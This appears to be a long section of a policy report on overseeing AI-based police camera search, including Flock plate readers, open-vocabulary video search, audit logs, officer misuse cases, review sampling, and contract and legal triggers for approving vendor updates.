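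Critics and supporters of the technology disagree about who should hold these permissions. Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, told Rankin and Lauer that judges should use warrants to decide whom the police may search for. Chuck Wexler, who heads a research organisation on policing, expected police departments' own policies to do more than changes by the company to achieve a good balance. Warrants make most sense for tracking one person over days or weeks. Requiring one for every search for an object such as a yellow bicycle would overwhelm the courts and protect hardly anyone.

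Whoever decides, the permission becomes a setting, and settings can change without anyone noticing. According to a City of Berkeley document (2026), one Californian city had 30 plate readers, and a setting that let agencies across the state search the data had been active on 29 of them since installation, without the city's approval. Over more than a year, more than 250 agencies ran about 600,000 unauthorised searches. Another setting had opened the data to federal agencies. The police chief shut down all 30 cameras on 2 February 2026, and the council ended the contract three weeks later.

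No officer in that city had to get around a filter or misuse a password. The town can guard against the same failure by having the system send its sharing settings every week to someone outside the police department, who compares them with the list the council approved. The contract should also forbid the vendor to change the settings without written consent.

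## Reviewing searches after the fact

A warehouse manager who types "person in a green jacket" may be looking for a thief or for union members, and a filter can't distinguish the two. Somebody has to read the search log afterwards, ask the manager for the reason and check whether there was a theft.

An open-vocabulary system has no fixed list of functions to prevent misuse, so controlling misuse depends more on whether the search log is detailed enough and whether anyone reads it.

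### What a useful log holds

In Security Management's *Clocking Flock*, Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, recommends logging who searched for what, when and why. When users search by typing a description, the log needs to include more than that, because the description alone doesn't show whom they found. The table shows what the small town could record when an officer looks for the man who attacked a worshipper outside the mosque.

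| What the log records | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| User and time | Officer 114, Friday, 14:52 | Whether the officer was on duty and working on the case |
| Exact query | "person in a grey hooded top" | Whether it matches what the witness said |
| Cameras and period | Ten nearest cameras, 13:30 to 14:30 | Whether the search went wider than the case needed |
| System's response | Allowed without a warning | Whether the officer had reworded a blocked search |
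| Results opened | 6 of 31 clips, with a small picture from each | Whom the officer looked at |
| Stated reason | Assault | Whether it fits the query |
| Case number | 2026-4471 | Whether the case existed before the search |
| Action taken | One clip exported to the case file | Whether pictures went anywhere else |

The results an officer opened matter much more in reviewing an open-vocabulary search than in reviewing a search for a number plate. An officer who follows a woman by her plate leaves the same number in the log every time. If he types "woman in a blue coat" on Monday and "woman with a red umbrella" on Tuesday, only the clips he opened show that he was looking at the same person.

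The town deletes its video after seven days, so someone who reviews the log once a month would find the queries but not the clips. The town could review searches every week, or keep one small picture from each opened clip until the review is finished. Alerts need their own log entries. Otherwise, a standing query that runs for 30 days may leave only a single line from the day somebody created it, with no record of the people it picked out or who received the alerts.

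### Officers caught through their searches

Flock Safety argues in *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026) that its logs make misuse easier to discover. The company says that publicly reported cases are rare among more than 140,000 monthly users, and that permanent logs often helped to identify the officers responsible. It adds that a dishonest officer without such technology would be just as likely to behave badly but less likely to get caught.

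Two recent cases in Georgia support this. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) reports that Savannah fired six police employees after Flock's audit software flagged possible misuse and the department investigated. DeKalb County police suspended eight employees after an audit but did not fire any of them.

The most detailed count comes from the Institute for Justice, which represents residents in lawsuits against plate-reader networks. Its *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* draws on media reports and public records, and listed at least 70 cases by November 2026. Nearly all of the officers lost their jobs and faced criminal charges. A Washington Post investigation also found dozens of cases, according to TechSpot's *Dozens of police officers accused of using license plate cameras* (2026). Ingraham's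 *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) describes the institute's wider database, which has more than 100 incidents, including wrongful stops.

Seventy officers among 140,000 users would be one in 2,000, but the list includes only those whom somebody caught and reported. According to the Institute for Justice, few of the cases began with an internal investigation, and most were discovered because a victim complained. According to the list, audits uncovered six cases, which may mean that internal checks are improving. Journalists uncovered at least five others, some after noticing odd patterns in public logs. In Milwaukee, an officer allegedly searched nearly 180 times in two months for his partner and one of the partner's exes. They found out by looking up their own number plates on a website that publishes Flock logs.

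The logs have therefore worked better as evidence than as a warning. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, allegedly searched more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. A deputy in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, searched for his ex-fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years. A weekly list of the plates each officer searched for most often would probably have exposed both, and would take a few minutes to read.

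A log can also name the wrong person. In Indianapolis, an officer allegedly tracked his ex-wife more than 1,000 times with a colleague's login. Croft describes a former sheriff's office employee in Georgia who allegedly used the office's system more than 60 times in three weeks after leaving. Atstupenas recommends giving each person an individual account and closing it when they leave. A reviewer can check the list of accounts against the list of staff.

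### Searches that nobody questioned

More than 80 agencies ran the plate searches with anti-Roma terms described earlier. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) found these searches in logs that the police already had. The searches ran through the systems of thousands of departments, and apparently no department flagged any of them as inappropriate. Eight searches by police in Irvine, California, covered 1,420 networks with a total of 29,364 plate readers.

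One explanation is the number of searches to review. A small agency that shares its data nationally would have to review about 150,000 a week, according to *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, an article on a website critical of the company. At one second per search, that would take one person almost 42 hours. When a thousand departments can see the same search, each may also assume that another will review it.

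The replies EFF received show how review can fail even after someone notices a problem. Sacramento police said they had reminded staff to be mindful of how they record investigative reasons. A representative in Irvine suggested using a case number or a different term. Either change would remove the offensive words from the log, but officers could keep running the same searches.

Some of those searches may have had a proper purpose. Police in Palos Heights, Illinois, said their two dozen or so searches were all part of one investigation into suspected contracting fraud, although they accepted that the language was wrong. In Grand Prairie, Texas, officers used an anti-Roma term six times with a feature that finds vehicles travelling together. EFF says this targeted a whole travelling community without specifying a crime. A reviewer who only looks for offensive words would treat the two departments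 alike, and would need the case files to tell them apart.

### From "hehehe" to a menu

In June 2025 Flock introduced a tool that was meant to block searches run for reasons that local law forbids, such as some searches related to abortion. The ACLU recounts that officers soon found the system would accept "investigation", or even "hehehe", as a reason. Tech Times UK's *A Cop Searched 19,000 Flock Cameras Across 1,558 Cities. His Reason* (2026) reports another EFF analysis, which found jokes and gibberish in the reason box, including "LMAO", the reason referred to in the headline.

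*Disproportionate by Default* reports that many officers typed no more than "inv" or "sus" in the box for giving a reason for a search, and that Flock replaced the box with a menu in January 2026. Officers can still choose a false reason from the menu.

The menu also makes questionable searches harder for reviewers to spot, because the officer picks an offence and the search then looks like any other. Much of what outsiders know about such searches comes from officers who typed the real reason. The Electronic Frontier Foundation found searches connected with demonstrations because officers had often entered just the word "protest". According to the ACLU of Oregon, reporters found thousands of searches tagged with terms such as "ICE" (the US immigration enforcement agency) and "deportee".

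A town can ask officers for a menu choice, a case number and a sentence in their own words. The menu choice makes the log easy to sort, and a reviewer can compare the sentence with the case file. If an officer searched for a green jacket and the file says the witness saw one, the reviewer can move on in a minute or two. If the file doesn't mention a green jacket, the reviewer can ask why the officer searched for one.

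### From number plates to typed descriptions

Most of this evidence concerns searches for number plates, but what it shows about how people behave probably applies to searches by typed description too. Officers can borrow a login or invent a reason for either kind of search, and a department that never reviews its plate searches is unlikely to review its description searches.

Searches by description are in one respect easier to review than searches by plate number, because any reviewer can see what is wrong with "people leaving the mosque" but can't judge a plate search without knowing whose car it is.

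But victims will find it harder to discover that an officer is using video search to follow them. The two people in Milwaukee could look up their own license plates, but a woman who finds a search for "woman in a blue coat" can't tell whether the officer meant her. Victims have exposed most of the known cases, so the town can't expect as many complaints, and its own review has to catch more of the misuse.

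### When a blocked search leaves no record

Two of Flock Safety's statements about its logs are difficult to reconcile. Its page on misuse says, "Every search is logged," but its page on search filters says that the platform does not "process, store, or log any prohibited queries".

The two statements may refer to different features. The second is about the filter that excludes networks from plate searches run for reasons they forbid, and FreeForm has a separate filter. The Dunwoody log that HaveIBeenFlocked published includes the full text of FreeForm queries marked "block", so Flock recorded at least some blocked descriptions. Alternatively, Flock may be counting only searches that ran, or it may mean that a network excluded from a search has no entry for it, while the officer's own department does. The wording doesn't settle this, but a buyer can find out in ten minutes by entering a forbidden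 reason from a test account and checking both agencies' logs.

Recording blocked searches matters because they are often the most informative part of the log. Suppose an officer gives "immigration" as the reason for a search, the filter excludes the town's cameras, and a minute later the officer runs the same search with the reason "investigation". A reviewer who sees both entries can ask why the reason changed, but the second entry alone looks routine. The town also needs records of blocked searches to count how many legitimate searches its filter stops and to notice when one user has tried forty forbidden queries in a week.

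A record of blocked searches about abortion could itself expose the women officers were looking for, which is a reasonable argument against keeping records of blocked searches. The town could keep them in a separate log that only the reviewer can open, and delete each entry after 90 days.

A log can also leave out details that a reviewer needs. In the Dunwoody log, asterisks replace the names and case numbers for the 606 searches by "Flock Intelligence", so Dunwoody's police couldn't check from their own log who had searched their cameras or for which case. Yet *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* quotes Flock as saying in September 2025 that agencies could trace who had accessed information, when and why.

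### Automated review

Flock's Audit Assistance continuously monitors searches and shows administrators those that differ from an agency's usual pattern. Flock made it generally available in April 2026 at no extra cost and called the older way of checking logs "manual, tedious, and reactive", according to Georgia CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026). About a third of agencies had turned it on before Flock made it compulsory from the end of the year, according to WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*.

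The Savannah cases show that the tool can find misuse, and Flock says agencies identified more misuse after it introduced the tool. But as the ACLU of Maine points out, nobody has independently evaluated the tool. Without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95% of them or 5%.

Comparing searches with an agency's usual pattern can miss widespread misuse. If half of a department searches for friends and neighbours, those searches are part of the usual pattern. The tool should be best at detecting someone who searches for one plate 400 times, as two of the Savannah officers allegedly did with people they knew. It may miss a single search for a new neighbour. The launch announcement mentions only plate searches, so a buyer should ask whether the tool also analyses typed descriptions.

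A town could test the tool by planting improper searches. Suppose an independent tester, without telling the reviewers, has a few officers run 50 such searches over three months, all aimed at volunteers. If the tool flags 30, its detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 72%. This estimate is rough and depends on how closely the planted searches resemble real misuse, but it is much better than none. The test also measures how well the human reviewers do.

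### How many searches to read

A reviewer can also read a random sample. If 0.5% of searches are improper, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

A sample of 200 searches has about a 63% chance of including at least one improper search, so more than a third of such samples would contain none. Raising the chance to 95% requires a sample of about 600.

Reviewers must also recognise an improper search when they read it. If they recognise only half of the improper searches they read, the rate they can detect is 0.25%, and the sample has to be twice as large.

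| Improper searches in the log | Share the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding one in 200 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | All | 63% | About 600 |
| 0.5% | Half | 39% | About 1,200 |
| 0.5% | One in ten | 10% | About 6,000 |
| 0.07% | All | 13% | About 4,300 |

These figures assume a log much larger than the sample. For a short log, the sample can be somewhat smaller. The last row uses a rate from Atlanta, where the city audited 115,578 searches and flagged about 79 for further review (Abusaid, 2026, *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*). The true rate of misuse could be lower or higher, because the city had not yet decided whether any of the flagged searches broke the rules, and the audit may have missed some improper searches.

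Whether a reviewer recognizes a problem search depends partly on who the reviewer is. Police in Fairfax County, Virginia, ran more than 150 of the searches with anti-Roma terms and defended them to EFF, saying that detectives must use the exact terms in existing case files. The same department was an early tester of Audit Assistance. The searches took place before the tool's general release, so they don't show that it failed. But a reviewer who shared the department's view would have approved them all, so someone from outside the department should do at least some of the reviewing.

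Even a random sample of 600 would miss most improper searches. The town's log holds 10,000 searches a year, so if 0.5% are improper, there are 50, and the sample would contain about three of them. The reviewer should therefore also read every search in the riskiest classes. In the town's log, these are 250 searches that tracked someone repeatedly and 50 for sensitive traits, including blocked attempts. With the random sample, that makes about 900 searches a year, or roughly an hour and a half of review a week at five minutes each. The random sample is still necessary because an improper search can fall into an ordinary class, as a search for green jackets would.

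Atstupenas adds some warning signs, including searches without a case and officers searching for themselves, family members or former partners, especially outside working hours. He also recommends reviewing searches at random times, because the certainty that somebody will review a search deters misuse more than the severity of the punishment does.

### Publishing the logs

There is a strong case for releasing search logs, because they let reporters and victims find misuse that departments had missed. But the logs also contain information about people the police have searched for, most of whom probably did nothing wrong. Gadget Review's *Police License Plate Searches Leak Into Public Search Results* reports that details of Flock searches ended up in web addresses that search engines could index. Anyone could see which plates the police had looked up, when, why and for which agency. A suspect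 could learn of an investigation that way, and a violent husband could learn that his wife had gone to the police.

Publishing a typed description can identify someone even if it contains no plate or name. In a small town, "woman in a yellow headscarf with a pushchair", published with a street, a time and the reason "domestic violence", may identify the woman to everyone who knows her.

Removing too much information from a log makes it useless. The public logs described in *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* show three asterisks in place of the user's identity. If every user appears this way, no reporter can see that one of them ran 300 searches at night. Giving each officer a random code that stays the same from month to month would hide the name and preserve the pattern. Plates could have codes too, but a town shouldn't create them by running the plate through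 a standard public formula. With 36 possible characters in seven positions, there are about 78 billion possible plates, and an ordinary graphics card could try them all in minutes.

The same article reports that a reader who had repeatedly downloaded public logs found that existing entries had changed more than they should have. The town can guard against this by sending a copy of each day's log to someone outside the police department, who can compare it with later versions.

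Three months after a typed search, the town could publish the officer's code, the class of search, the number of cameras, the period, the offence and whether a reviewer found a matching case. An independent reviewer would see the exact words and the pictures. A driver who proves ownership of a car could ask how often officers had searched for its plate, and the town would answer unless that would endanger an open investigation. The town can't offer the same service to someone who suspects that an officer has been searching for her by her clothes. The reviewer would have to look through the pictures from that officer's searches, if the town has kept them.

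## Deciding when an update needs fresh approval

The small town's capability statement describes its network as of 1 December 2026. The risk ratings, test results and search form all depend on that description. The vendor can make it wrong overnight with a software update, without any new cameras, on-site work or a vote.

Stanley and Yu (2026) point out in *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police* that companies used to have no live, remote control over products once they had sold them to police departments. With cloud subscriptions, companies keep that control after the sale. Bloomberg Law reported that when Flock announced its natural-language search in August 2025, it was adding AI to products that police departments already used. According to the ACLU of Maine, Flock's plate readers, which used to supply still photographs, were also due to offer live video and 15-second clips of passing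 cars.

At a council hearing in Longmont, Colorado, covered by Yellow Scene, software engineer Kellen Lesk explained that companies often load a device with more software than the customer uses, then turn features on or off remotely with settings called feature flags. Lesk also said that Flock's cameras already contained disabled face recognition. That claim was a guess, but the method is common.

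### Four kinds of change

Even a seemingly harmless update, such as a better model for the same queries, can change how every alert behaves. Embeddings from two different models generally can't be compared, so the vendor has to rebuild the index and recompute each saved description. The old thresholds also no longer mean the same thing. If the new model wrongly accepts ten times as many crops at the same threshold, staff get ten times as many false alerts.

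An update can let users make new kinds of query. A plate reader that accepted only descriptions of vehicles may start to accept "person in a red coat", or a system that searched recordings may start to offer standing queries.

The vendor or the operator can also make a search cover more cameras or footage. Shortly after their plate readers went live, police in Lynnwood, Washington, learned that a nationwide search feature gave outsiders more access than the city had authorised, and had Flock Safety disable it. Mountain View, the Californian city that shut down its 30 plate readers, took more than a year to discover similar access. In both cities, many more people could run the same queries.

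Finally, somebody can link the system to other databases without changing the cameras or the model.

### Substantial modification in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change made after the system goes on sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment. The change must also either affect whether the system still meets the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. A customer who makes such a change to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

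This gives providers a reason to write broad plans. If the original assessment describes yearly model replacements and how the provider will test them, the provider can make those replacements without repeating the assessment. That is sensible for a better model, but it would be much less so if a line in the plan about "improved search" also covered using the system to search for people for the first time.

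The rule has a larger gap for plate readers because it applies only to high-risk systems. Adding face search for identification would make a plate reader high-risk, but adding search by clothing might not. Connecting more cameras probably wouldn't count as a modification. A link to arrest records could put the system on the high-risk list if police use it for profiling.

The high-risk duties start in December 2027. They will cover a system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly. However, the original Act required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

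The GDPR already has a simpler trigger for shops and employers. Article 35 requires an organisation to review its impact assessment when the risk from the processing changes. Any of the four kinds of change can alter that risk, whatever the vendor calls the product.

### New, distinct or merely enhanced

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act comes closer to defining when an update creates something new. The version the New York City Council passed in 2020 required the police to publish a draft policy 90 days before using "any new surveillance technology", but only an addendum to an existing policy for "enhancements". When the NYPD announced several new tools in April 2023, including robots, it told City & State New York (2023) that they were "enhancements to these existing technologies", meaning cameras and GPS devices. On that reading, the 90-day notice did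 not apply.

New York City Council's *Local Law 56 of 2025* made that argument harder to make. The 90-day notice now applies to any "new and distinct surveillance technology", and technologies are distinct if they "differ in function". The examples include fixed cameras, cameras on autonomous robots and cameras equipped with facial recognition. The police still need only an addendum to enhance a technology or use it "for a purpose or in a manner not previously disclosed". Routine updates need neither a notice nor an addendum if they "do not materially alter surveillance functions or capabilities".

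The example of facial recognition matters most here, because software may be the only difference between a facial recognition camera and an ordinary fixed one. By the same reasoning, a camera network that starts letting users search for people by description has a different function from one that only records them. But the law doesn't mention free-text search, and the police could argue that detectives have always looked through footage for people in red coats.

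The public may learn very little from an addendum. NYPD's policy *Closed-Circuit Television (CCTV) Systems* (2026) lists an October 2023 addendum with the description "Updated to reflect current functions of NYPD CCTV systems." A resident can't tell from that entry which functions were new. Even for a distinct technology, the law gives the public 45 days to comment but lets the police commissioner decide.

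### What cities have reviewed

Some US cities give elected councillors a vote on surveillance technology. Their ordinances are stronger than New York's, but somebody still has to recognise that an update needs a vote.

San Diego's ordinance covers software that "observes, collects, retains, analyzes, processes, or shares information", as quoted in the San Diego Police Department's *2025 Annual Surveillance Report*. Video search fits that definition, but the council added exemptions in 2024. According to KPBS (2024), councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera voted against the changes and called "software that supercharges the technology that has been approved" a serious concern.

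In December 2025 San Diego's police signed a contract for Flock Nova, which combines data from sources such as plate readers and emergency calls. The public learned of it in April 2026 from Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026) reports that nobody had told the city's privacy board or council either. The police said the contract was exempt because the software analyses data from technology the city had already approved. They say they are not using Nova and don't plan to put plate-reader data into it. The board's chair, Tim Blood, did not challenge the exemption, but said that adding data from an approved surveillance technology would be an expansion that needs the board's review.

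Few cities, if any, seem to have voted specifically on free-text search for people. Oakland considered a similar capability for vehicles. The Oakland Police Department's *Automated License Plate Reader Surveillance Impact Report* (2023) listed what officers could search for if the city moved to Flock, including colour, make, type, roof racks, logos and spare tyres. The department acknowledged that such searches could raise additional privacy concerns, and proposed to rely on audits. Oakland could review these features because they formed a list, but a text box that accepts any description would have needed a different kind of review.

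In *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), Berkeley's police oversight board objected that the city had assessed plate readers, fixed cameras, private video feeds and drones one at a time, although all would run on a single Flock platform. An existing policy banned such integration, but a proposed revision would delete the ban and let the police combine the systems without a new assessment.

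The board also found a contract clause that let Flock make any upgrade it considered necessary to stay competitive, without the city's consent. The board had received the contract less than 27 hours before its meeting. In May the council extended the camera contract and postponed the drones, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026).

### Whether plate-reader laws cover people

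State plate-reader laws may cover a picture of a pedestrian taken by one camera but not a picture of the same person taken by another. California's law defines a plate-reader system as a searchable database built by cameras and algorithms that turn pictures of license plates into data. The law protects any information collected through such a system, so it probably covers a pedestrian in the background of a plate-reader photograph. A video camera that doesn't read plates falls outside the definition, even if an officer searches the images from both cameras with the same sentence.

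The California law also requires public agencies to hear comments at a public meeting before they start a plate-reader programme, but it does not require another meeting when the programme gains a new kind of search.

Virginia's 2025 law defines the data more broadly, to include vehicles' identifying features and peripheral images, so its 21-day limit on keeping data should also cover images of the pedestrian. That limits how far back an officer can search, but the law was not written for ordinary video cameras. Anyone checking a newer state law should look at how it defines the device and the data, and whether its permitted uses would allow a search for a person by description.

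### The case against approving every update

Vendors and police have a good argument against repeated approval. A security fix that waits 90 days for approval leaves the cameras open to attack in the meantime. Better models can also be fairer, as SteerViT was after additional training, and a town that had to wait for a council vote on such an update would keep the more biased model for longer. According to Citizen Portal, the San Diego mayor's office made a broader version of this argument for the 2024 exemptions, saying they would avoid unintended operational consequences.

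Critics answer that if a council approves a product by name, it approves whatever the product becomes. A council that approved "Flock" a few years ago, for example, was approving a plate reader.

Oakland's privacy commission avoided part of this problem when police wanted to replace Crime Tracer, which searches several police databases at once. According to the draft minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), the commission struck the request for a new vendor from the annual report it was reviewing and recommended that any new vendor be required to follow the existing use policy. If rules apply to functions in this way, a city's limits stay in force when it changes suppliers or when an existing supplier adds a feature.

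The burden may also be lighter than vendors fear. The NYPD, the largest police department in the country, published 37 surveillance policies and amended them 16 times between 2020 and early 2025, or three to four times a year, according to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's compliance efforts with the POST Act* (2025). However, the department largely decided for itself which changes needed an amendment.

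Feature flags can address most of both sides' concerns. A vendor can send every customer the same security fixes and keep new functions off for each customer until that customer agrees. A new model is harder to handle because nobody can list everything it will newly recognise, so the town has to test it.

### Triggers for reassessment

The town could use these rules, which sort updates by what they change for the people on camera.

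| Change | Before it goes live | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Security or bug fix with no new function | Install it at once and file the vendor's note | Technical manager |
| New model for the same queries | Retest accuracy, bias and alert thresholds | Police chief, or the council if the test finds a new ability |
| New kind of query, or a looser filter | Rewrite the capability statement, then assess and test | Council |
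| More cameras, more agencies or older footage | Recalculate the risk table | Police chief for up to 10% more cameras; council for anything else |
| Link to a database or to other software | Assess the combined system | Council |

The 10% limit is a judgement, but the town should measure it from the last total the council approved. Otherwise, five successive increases of 9% would enlarge the network by 54% without a vote.

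To retest a model, the tester should run the same queries on the old and new versions and look at those where the results differ. Suppose the old model fails 33 of 300 queries and the new one fails 27, having fixed 20 failures and introduced 14. If the two models were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about two times in five. The town can't yet conclude that accuracy has improved, and it should tell officers about the 14 searches that no longer work.

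The tester should also keep a list of searches that fail now and that the town wants to keep failing, such as a search for a small union badge 15 metres from a camera. If the new model finds the badge, the town has gained an ability, even though the vendor described the update as an improvement in accuracy.

### Contract terms

The town can enforce these rules only if the contract gives it time to apply them and a way to refuse. It needs the following terms:

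1. New functions stay off until the town accepts them in writing. "Off" means that the software does not index footage for the new function, as well as rejecting the search.
2. The vendor gives 60 days' notice of each new function or model, stating what users will be able to ask, which footage the system will search and what it will return. Security fixes need no notice, but the vendor may not use them to activate anything else.
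3. The town, or a tester it chooses, can try the update in a separate account before it goes live.
4. The town can refuse a function and keep the existing service and its security fixes at the same price until the contract ends. If the vendor can't keep supporting an old model, the town can leave and get back the unused part of its fee.
5. If the vendor activates a function without consent, it pays a fixed penalty and the town can end the contract immediately.

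The term on testing matters because a cloud vendor can decide who can test its product. Stanley and Yu report that Flock has prevented the research firm IPVM from testing its products independently.

Berkeley's contract shows why the town needs the penalty and the right to leave. According to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board, the contract limited Flock's total liability to a year's fees, about $65,000 to $80,000 per programme. A breach by Flock allowed the city to leave only if it was material and the company failed to fix it within 30 days. The board recommended written consent for changes to data access, sharing and lookup features, a penalty outside the liability limit, and a right to leave without proving a breach.

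A small town may lack the bargaining power to get all five terms, but it can still sign for a shorter period. In July 2026, Cleveland cut its plate-reader contract from a year to six months and required quarterly reports to the council, according to Signal Cleveland.

### A plate-reader contract that gains search for people

Suppose the vendor tells the town on 1 February 2027 that officers will be able to search the town's 60 plate readers for people from 2 April. The readers can already photograph pedestrians, so the update needs no new hardware. Officers can already search 55 video cameras for people, and a salesperson might reasonably call the update the same feature on more devices.

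Under the town's rules, adding the plate readers to the search is a new kind of query for those cameras and a much wider pool for the existing search. At the rate used in the risk assessment, a seven-day search for a red coat would return about 1,932 sightings on 115 cameras instead of 924 on 55. A 30-day alert would go off about 8,280 times instead of 3,960. Plate readers probably record fewer pedestrians than cameras in a shopping street, so the tester should count the pedestrians they record before the council relies on these figures.

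The police might have a good reason to want the update. If the only camera on the road out of town is a plate reader, it may hold the last picture of a missing child. The council could refuse the general search but let a supervisor turn it on for named plate readers in a missing-person case, for 24 hours at a time. The software would index people in those readers' pictures only after the supervisor turned the search on, and indexing should take minutes for a few cameras.

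After 2 April, someone outside the police department should search the plate readers for "person in a red coat" every month and confirm that the system refuses. The town shouldn't rely on the vendor to report a change. According to the Berkeley board, Flock reactivated a camera in Eugene, Oregon, that the police had ordered it to shut down, and the department found out from a community member.
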